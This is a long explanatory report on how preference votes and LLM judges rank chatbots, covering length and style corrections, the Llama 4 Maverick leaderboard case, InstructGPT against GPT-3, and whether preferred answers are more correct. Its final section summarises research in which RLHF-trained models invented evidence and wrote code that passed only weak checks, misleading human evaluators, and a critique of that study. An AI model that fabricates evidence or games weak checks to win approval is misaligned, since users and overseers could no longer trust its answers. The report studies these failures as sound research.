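Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 4th to 11th on a subset of harder prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for first. LMSYS had opened its post with users' questions about why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The corrected ranking agrees better with those users' impressions, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it is right.

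### How Arena handles style in late 2026

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view for text on 28 October 2026.

The choice between the two rankings still matters. Nemotron 3 Ultra's lead over Nemotron 3.5 Super corresponds to winning 55% of their matches without style control, but only 51% with it.

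LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, found the coefficients fairly stable over time. They don't necessarily carry over to other tasks. In August 2025 LMArena noticed that style had different effects when models answered using web search, and it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

Arena has also used the method for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias in May. Position is much easier to correct for than length, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so removing the effect of position can't remove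 any merit.

### When the judge is a language model

AlpacaEval, the test that Zhang and colleagues used to measure the effect of DPO, has an LLM judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its original score was a plain win rate, so a model could raise its score by writing longer answers, which LLM judges tend to prefer. Researchers often call this length bias "verbosity bias". It is a particular problem during development, because a judge costs little enough to run on every trial version of a model, and a team that always keeps the highest-scoring version may be selecting for length without noticing.

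*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other features, then repeats the predictions with the length difference set to zero. Suppose the regression gives a model's answer a 60% chance of winning, and its greater length contributes 0.3 to the log-odds. Removing that 0.3 lowers the chance to 53%.

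AlpacaEval's formula for length differs from Arena's. According to LMSYS, it divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies tanh, which flattens out towards 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. Beyond that, extra length barely changes the prediction. This seems sensible, because Zhao and colleagues found that reward models' preference for length also levels off.

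One way to test such a correction is to tell a model to be more verbose. This doesn't make the model more capable, so the corrected score should hardly change. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports that the corrected score changes less than the uncorrected one. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The higher correlation suggests that the judge had favoured length more than Arena's users did. It doesn't establish that the corrected ranking measures quality, because the Arena ranking used as the standard was also affected by people's preference for longer answers. Arena did not introduce style control until some months later.

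AlpacaEval's correction does not cover formatting. Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with an LLM judge, has added style control, according to the project's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *Arena-Hard-Auto*.

Arena may come to rely more on automated judging. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), in July 2026 it introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. These reward models could learn the voters' preference for longer answers, so their rankings need the same scrutiny as the votes. Arena also began ranking models by factual accuracy that month.

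### Tone and waiting time

A correction removes only the effects of the features it includes. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to Arena's formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each reply on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that these wins came from users who had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and favoured the model that complied.

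These win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the replies, and the stronger models may have been more cheerful. In the full regression, which adjusts for the model, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, which is practically zero. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a strong preference for emojis. They measured preferences differently, but the regression gives no reason to think that Arena's voters share that preference.

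*SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Users of Scale's chat application occasionally see two anonymous replies mid-conversation, one from the model they are already using and one from a rival model. About 60% of participants had made three comparisons or fewer, so most were casual users.

When two replies differed by 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%. Most of the remaining 13% were presumably ties. These figures don't adjust for the models either, so Scale fitted a regression with terms for the differences in token count, Markdown and loading time. Unlike Arena, Scale didn't divide the difference in tokens by the total.

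After all three corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest replies, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 stayed ninth, although correcting for Markdown alone lifted it to fifth. Scale had shown o3's output as the API returned it, often without Markdown. Part of o3's low uncorrected rank may therefore be due to missing Markdown, which a developer could request with one sentence of instructions.

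Users also tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load. Scale suggests they associate a longer wait with more careful work. But some models take longer because they reason before answering, and Scale found that this reasoning helped on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the correction removed credit for that improvement.

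### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The leaderboard's prestige gives developers a reason to tune models for its voters. In April 2025 Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, but a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was on the leaderboard. After questions from the community, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy was not what it expected from model providers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

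Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its position on the leaderboard would have received a different model from the one ranked. Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the ranked model and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. In its statement, Arena did not accuse Meta of deception, and training a chat model on preferences is common practice.

The tuning seems to have worked. LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with an example ranking based on votes released in July 2025, without style control. The experimental version is ninth, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the downloadable version is not in the top ten.

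When Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone, the experimental model dropped in rank, and so did xAI's Grok-3. Some of the experimental model's appeal therefore came from features that a program can count or classify. The rest could be real quality or charm that the regression doesn't measure.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that offers a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on the site. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

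Developers can still test several anonymous versions and release whichever they like. Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release, which guards against a version that did well by luck. These votes don't help if the developer chose the version with the most appealing style, because its style will still appeal to voters. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developer, who can use them to improve the model.

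### How a correction can remove merit

LMSYS warned in its original post that style control is observational. Nobody assigned length to answers at random, so something else may cause an answer to be both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where step-by-step answers are longer and also more likely to be right.

Suppose a model's answers are a standard deviation longer than its rival's and win 60% of the time. Using the coefficient of 0.249, the correction reduces this to 54%. That is fair if the coefficient reflects only a taste for length, but if voters chose the longer answers purely for the information in them, the original 60% was fair. The fair win rate is probably somewhere between the two, but we can't determine it from the votes.

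A model that pads its answers may fare worse still, because the padding can count against it twice. If its content is exactly as good as its rival's but it adds a standard deviation of filler that voters dislike, it might win only 45% of the time. The correction then deducts the average benefit of length, which this model never received, and lowers its expected win rate to 39%.

This happens because the formula has one length coefficient for all models and prompts. That coefficient is an average over answers whose extra length consisted of examples, working, repetition or unrequested advice, so the correction can be wrong for a particular model even when it is about right for the field as a whole.

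A company that wants customers to like a chatbot's default answers has good reason to compare models on uncorrected scores, since customers will see the length and formatting too. A developer who plans to specify length and layout may learn more from scores corrected for them. But corrected scores only estimate how the models would compare at equal length. To find out how well each model writes when told to be brief, the developer has to give the models that instruction and compare the results.

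### What a randomised trial would add

An experiment could settle much of this by assigning style at random. To test formatting, the site could keep each answer's wording unchanged and randomly show it either with its Markdown or as plain text. Formatting would then be unrelated to the quality of the answer, so any difference in votes between the two groups would be an effect of the presentation.

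LMArena has enough traffic to test whether formatting sways votes. A trial would need about 20,000 votes to detect that formatting raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise to 56% would take only about 540 votes. The dataset LMArena released in July 2025 contains 140,000 conversations.

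Length is harder to randomise than formatting, because shortening an answer usually changes its content. A site could randomly ask the same model for a brief or a full answer, which would measure the effect of requesting a longer one. To separate the effect of information from that of padding, it would also need to compare versions that differ only in repetition and versions that differ only in useful detail. The results might justify correcting for length that comes from repetition but not for length that comes from useful detail.

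LMSYS wrote in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown. Arena has kept a log of its method changes since July 2025, and no such trial appears in it up to 26 October 2026, though a trial that left the scoring unchanged might not have been logged. The closest substitutes are the altered pairs used by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by Soumik, which hold the content roughly constant. However, few people judged these pairs, and they had not asked the questions themselves.

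## Whether a small aligned model can be judged better than a large unaligned one

People sometimes prefer a small aligned model to a base model more than a hundred times its size, as OpenAI's raters did in 2022. This is mainly because a base model often doesn't attempt the task, regardless of its ability. The small model still does much worse than the large one on most tests with right and wrong answers.

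### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the base model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

This result comes from an indirect comparison. Raters compared every model's answers with those of one baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had gone through SFT but not preference training. OpenAI chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the range. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the baseline more often than they preferred the original GPT-3 to it. The researchers report direct comparisons only between models with 175 billion parameters.

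Indirect comparisons can mislead because raters may use different criteria when the opponent changes, and the Bradley-Terry model does not account for this. In a hypothetical example, one model beats the common opponent 40% of the time and another beats it 20% of the time. Their odds are 0.67 and 0.25, so under Bradley-Terry the first model should beat the second with odds of 2.67, or 73% of the time.

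Other figures in the paper can be used to check this method. The largest InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time. Two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, beat the SFT model 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. From these figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87% of the time and the T0 version 88%. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT won 78% and 79% of the time. The indirect method predicted the right winner both times but overestimated the margin. Raters would therefore probably prefer the small InstructGPT to GPT-3 in a direct comparison too, though by less than the indirect figures imply.

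The test prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written most of them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. They did not adjust the win rates for answer length, but they told raters that long or rambling answers were unhelpful.

### Why the larger model lost

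GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked, even when it could. One test prompt shows a short Python function and asks what the list C is for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. The largest InstructGPT model explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time.

Another prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe, giving an oven temperature and a baking time. InstructGPT began the same way but then listed the ingredients. It made up some quantities, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef, but its answer would still be more useful to someone going to the shop. The researchers picked both prompts as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often GPT-3 went wrong.

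Raters also answered yes-or-no questions about the responses. They found that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3, and more often kept to explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less" and used language suitable for a customer assistant. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

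These comparisons combine all three model sizes, so they show what alignment improved on average, but not whether the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT made up less information than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 did, but the smallest one did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

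### What each step added

Comparing the 175-billion-parameter models directly helps separate the effects of prompting, SFT and preference training. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, a passage placed before the user's request that shows the model how to respond. Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidate prompts, and OpenAI used the one that gave GPT-3's responses the highest reward-model score.

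| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

Giving GPT-3 the few-shot prompt reduced InstructGPT's lead from 1.73 to 0.90 in log-odds. About half of the original lead therefore came from GPT-3 not having been shown what to do. Ouyang and colleagues report that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was still judged better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when GPT-3 had this prompt.

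SFT improved GPT-3 further when the researchers scored all the models against the common opponent. The table doesn't show this difference because 71% and 73% are within the margin of error of each other. Preference training then added a large improvement, with the finished InstructGPT beating the SFT model in almost three-quarters of comparisons. Mixing ordinary text back into the training hardly affected raters' choices.

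OpenAI's comparison with FLAN and T0 shows that fine-tuning on instructions isn't enough by itself. OpenAI used about a million examples from each of these public collections, compared with about 13,000 prompts for its own SFT model, yet raters preferred the SFT model. The kind of request in the examples evidently mattered more than the number of examples. The public collections consist largely of tasks a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas.

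### How far a prompt can go

Prompting works better on large models than on small ones, which matters when comparing a small aligned model with a large base model. Askell and colleagues tested a prompt of 14 conversations on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. With the prompt, the models more often preferred the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, and the improvement grew with model size.

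The prompted models also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the 14 conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. The models must have learned from ordinary text how such an assistant would behave, and the prompt was enough to make them behave that way.

Small models usually did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt than without it, presumably because it interfered with the task. Large models did about equally well either way. A large base model can therefore gain more and lose less from prompting than a small one.

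However, a 4,600-word prompt takes up roughly 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens these models could read at a time. Askell and colleagues avoided this with a method they call context distillation. They trained the model to assign the same probabilities to an answer without the prompt as it had assigned with it. The resulting model behaves like an assistant by default, and training it this way requires no preference pairs.

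Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have serious limits. A prompted model imitates an assistant described in text, so it may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, and a general description of an honest assistant can't achieve that.

### Whether alignment can replace size

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make their models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) The researchers recommended investing in alignment over larger models, at least for the kinds of task their customers had.

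The benchmark results in the same paper are evidence against treating alignment as a substitute for size. The table below gives scores on four tests in which each model's prompt began with worked examples, so GPT-3 also had a guide to the expected answers.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
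| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

The small InstructGPT scored between 11 and 23 points lower than the large GPT-3 on all four, although raters preferred its answers when the prompts came from customers. Its scores were close to those of a GPT-3 of its own size, but clearly worse in translation. Alignment changed how the small model responded to requests but did not give it a larger model's abilities.

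Summarisation may be an exception. The small InstructGPT scored 0.214 for overlap with the reference summaries of news articles, compared with 0.196 for the large GPT-3. But the paper gives identical scores for news articles and Reddit posts, probably by mistake, so this result is uncertain.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time. The largest InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time, so size made a large difference and alignment made little. The task is narrow, and these may not be the versions of InstructGPT that OpenAI's raters judged. But a user might plausibly give this instruction, so even the ability to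 follow instructions doesn't always come from alignment.

### What alignment costs at different sizes

Researchers call the abilities that a model loses in preference training the alignment tax. On the same four tests, the versions of InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues trained without mixing in ordinary text lost the following number of points compared with GPT-3 models of equal size:

| Test | Loss at 1.3 billion parameters | Loss at 175 billion parameters |
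|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| French to English translation | 9.7 | 13.4 |

The larger model lost more on every test, both in points and as a share of its original score. Askell and colleagues found the opposite pattern with prompting, which harmed small models and left large ones about as capable as before. The two results are compatible because reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters and prompting doesn't, so the effect of size on the alignment tax depends on the method.

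When alignment training also included ordinary text, the largest InstructGPT matched or beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and SQuADv2, and fell about 2 points short on DROP and 3 on translation. A developer could therefore align a large model and keep nearly all of its measured ability.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

A smaller model with preference training has also outperformed a larger one without it when both had been trained on the task. Stiennon and colleagues compared models trained to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

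This comparison is also indirect, since both models were compared with the human summaries rather than with each other. In one respect it is stronger evidence than the GPT-3 result, because the larger model did attempt the task. If summary length accounts for a third of the 18-point gap, as it did for the 6.7-billion-parameter models, about 12 points remain.

Summarisation suits a small model because the post being summarised contains all the facts the model needs. The model has to choose the important points and state them clearly, and people's comparisons of summaries show directly how well it does this. Answering a question about medicine or history requires knowledge that a model can't learn from comparisons of style.

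Size still helped even for summaries, where the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Raters gave the larger model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries.

### Copying the manner of a stronger model

A small model can also do well with raters by imitating the style of a better one. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning open base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They used SFT with no preference training, so the study is better evidence of what raters reward than of what RLHF does to a model.

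About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure includes ties, so the small model's win rate was lower. The evaluation left out prompts about code because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

The imitation models had improved in one important way. They stayed on task, which their base models often failed to do. But training on the broad collection of conversations brought no gain on any of three tests of ability, and sometimes a loss:

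- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects
- Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia
- HumanEval, a programming test

One example in the paper compares answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model to a technical question about reinforcement learning. Both answers open with an overview, list differences and end with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have trouble telling them apart.

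Fine-tuning on more conversations hardly changed the ratings, but starting from a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues argued that fine-tuning could not close the gap because it used about a thousandth as much text as the original training. They concluded that developers of open models should focus on building better base models.

Fine-tuning did add knowledge when the data was narrow enough. ChatGPT generated 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, and a model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. A small model can therefore catch up with a much stronger one in a limited area, but only if someone knows in advance which area matters and collects the right data for it.

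### Comparisons from 2026

Like InstructGPT, the imitation models are now obsolete. Newer experiments show that the gain from preference training varies widely between base models. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained base models on rankings of five answers scored by a reward model. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each aligned model's answers with those of its base model on 805 prompts.

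Their method, f-RPO, raises DPO's implicit reward for answers near the top of a ranking and lowers it for those further down. The table shows the win rates for its two main variants and for two earlier ways of learning from rankings.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81% | 66% | 95% | 55% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70% | 69% | 88% | 51% |
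| Mallows-RCPO | 59% | 62% | 83% | 51% |
| PL-DPO (DPO for rankings) | 57% | 51% | 69% | 49% |

With the best method, Llama 3B beat its base model almost every time, while Llama 8B was only slightly ahead of its own. An aligned model that wins 95% of comparisons with a base model of its own size could probably also beat a much larger one, but a model that wins 55% would lose its advantage if the opponent were even modestly better. Whether a small aligned model beats a large base model therefore depends heavily on the models and the training method.

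Haldar and colleagues also tested whether aligned models could recognise good answers, by measuring how often a model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, to the best of five answers. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the best variant of preference training raised this from 24% to 29%, where chance would give 20%, so the model still usually failed to pick out the best answer.

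Users of chat products rarely choose between an aligned model and a base model, because companies align their large models too. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super is a more realistic example. It did much better than the far larger Nemotron 3 Ultra with an LLM judge, though not in people's votes. But Super is also newer and was trained differently, so its success with the LLM judge doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

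### What decides the comparison

The mix of prompts can determine which model wins. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small aligned model beats a large base model on 80% of requests for writing or advice, where the base model tends to stray from the request, but on only 30% of questions that need knowledge or careful reasoning. The small model then wins 70% of comparisons overall if four-fifths of the prompts ask for writing or advice, but 40% if only one-fifth do. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, which favoured the small InstructGPT.

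The result also depends on whether raters can check the difficult answers. If they can't, they may choose the small model's confident and tidy reply 60% of the time instead of 30%. Even if four-fifths of the prompts are difficult, the small model would then win 64% of comparisons while giving the worse answer to most prompts.

A small aligned model is therefore most likely to win fairly against a large base model without a good prompt, when people want ordinary writing or want something done with a text they provide, and the small model is already competent at the task. The large model should win when the work needs broad knowledge or difficult reasoning and the judges can check the result. Good prompting or alignment gives it a further advantage.

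Aligning InstructGPT took so little computing compared with training its base model that a developer who could afford the large model could usually afford to align it too. The small model would still cost far less to run. For rewriting emails or summarising short posts, that saving may be worth more than a slightly higher win rate.

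## Whether preferred answers are more correct

Preferred answers tend to be more correct when raters can check them. When raters lack the time, knowledge or source material to check, they go by how an answer reads, and preference training can then raise their approval without making the model more accurate. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training, partly because the best-known experiment on the question had serious flaws.

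### Perceived and measured quality

Perceived quality is what a rater reports, such as a vote or a mark out of seven. Measured quality is how well an answer does on a test that doesn't depend on the rater's impression, such as a comparison with a known solution. For example, a rater can read advice on removing a wine stain with hydrogen peroxide and report that it is clear and covers every step. Someone has to try the advice to find out whether it removes the stain and whether the peroxide bleaches the shirt.

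A simple model shows how much depends on the rater's ability to check. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and the other is wrong but better presented. With probability q, the rater notices which is correct and chooses it. Otherwise the rater goes by presentation and picks the wrong answer with probability s. Then

P(wrong answer chosen) = (1 − q) × s

Suppose a rater comparing a correct answer with a wrong one always chooses the correct answer if they notice the error, but chooses the wrong answer 80% of the time if they miss it. A rater who notices the error 60% of the time then chooses the wrong answer in 32% of comparisons. A rater who notices it only 20% of the time does so in 64%.

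Training magnifies both results. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that produces both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the correct answer more than 99.9% of the time if it learns from the more careful rater and less than 1% of the time if it learns from the other. Preference training can therefore improve accuracy even when raters often make mistakes, as long as they choose the correct answer more often than not and the reward model learns to recognise correct answers to new questions.

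### People's judgements before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether the answers a model gave before and after RLHF were correct, using two tasks for which the correct result was known.

In the first task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 participants, all experienced readers, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the second task, from the APPS dataset, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to assess each program and could run it on their own test cases.

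The researchers further trained 7-billion-parameter SFT models with PPO. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they based the reward directly on how people test code. Participants in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

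Participants then judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset without knowing which model had written them. In all three settings, approval rose but accuracy hardly changed.

| | Passages, Arena reward model | Passages, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgements before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
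| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The rates at which people accepted wrong answers come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it could answer. With the task-specific reward model, participants made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. On the programs, they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF, so they weren't trying less hard.

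Both versions of the model invented evidence for wrong answers about the passages. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and one participant said they agreed because of statistics that the model had invented. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so participants relied more on running tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the participant tried but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of them.

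Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the misleading answers came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result follows fairly directly from the design, because the reward came from passing a few simple tests and the participants also judged programs by running a few simple tests. It shows what happens when a model is trained against the same weak check that people later use. It is weaker evidence about reward models trained on preference pairs, because the programming setting didn't have one.

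### What was wrong with the experiment

The passage results face a more serious objection. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482 tokens before passing them to the model. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text contained enough information to answer the question, and it rated the text insufficient in 86–88% of cases.

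The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they couldn't tell a true quotation from an invented one. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. It couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could earn a higher reward only by sounding convincing.

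The critics then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The reward model in this run was trained on ordinary preferences between chat answers, so training on preferences improved correctness once the relevant evidence was available.

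To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even then, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the decline in the original set-up also depended on something else, perhaps the older model.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defended their design by arguing that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that real raters can't check a long article for every answer. That is a fair description of some rating work, but the participants in their experiment could see the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood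 in for. Their paper also presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention that the stories had been shortened.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgements, so it is unknown whether people would also accept more of the wrong answers that remain after the corrected training. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

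Together, the two studies support the conclusion that RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate if the reward can't depend on the truth. This is a narrower claim than the original paper's title. The size of the increases in the table is weak evidence of how much this happens in a well-run training process.

### Errors that raters overlook

The participants in that experiment were judging difficult material, but other raters also miss errors that are much easier to find. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with postgraduate degrees and two LLM judges compared the answers.

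The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, shown here for five of the 12 kinds of answer:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
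| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to choosing the wrong answer 58% of the time. The errors were obvious. For example, one answer about managing stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Experts would have chosen the short correct answer about 69% of the time, but this figure is rough because they judged only 200 comparisons.

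Every group put the long correct answer first, so none of them preferred errors for their own sake. But the crowd workers' ratings were close together, as one would expect if many of them chose almost at random. Their votes may reflect hurried reading more than a considered view that length matters more than truth. In either case, a reward model trained on those votes would learn the same preferences.

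GPT-4 penalised major errors heavily but still rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. When Wu and Aji asked it to rate accuracy alone, it put the short correct answers well ahead, at 1158 to 993. It could detect the errors but had given them less weight than detail in its overall ratings. Asking crowd workers about accuracy made little difference, since they rated short answers with major errors almost as high as short correct ones.

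### What LLM judges penalise

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar imbalance in later LLM judges. The researchers took a model that did well on Arena-Hard-Auto, altered all its answers in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible without removing any factual claims lowered it by 63%, and giving them an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

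These alterations differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence of a long answer and a single false statement leaves most of it intact. People would probably mark down a sarcastic assistant too. But a wrong fact can make an answer useless or harmful, and the judge penalised it much less than brevity.

Feuer and colleagues also had four LLM judges compare answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Across the models tested, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the same judge gave both scores in the same reply and may have formed a general impression first, then assigned a style score to match. The altered answers are better evidence because the researchers controlled what had changed.

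An answer can also seem reliable because it contains the kind of detail found in reliable answers. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), LLM judges favour citations, figures and technical terms but neglect whether they are correct, which may encourage models to invent them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, invented statistics also made an answer seem reliable to a person.

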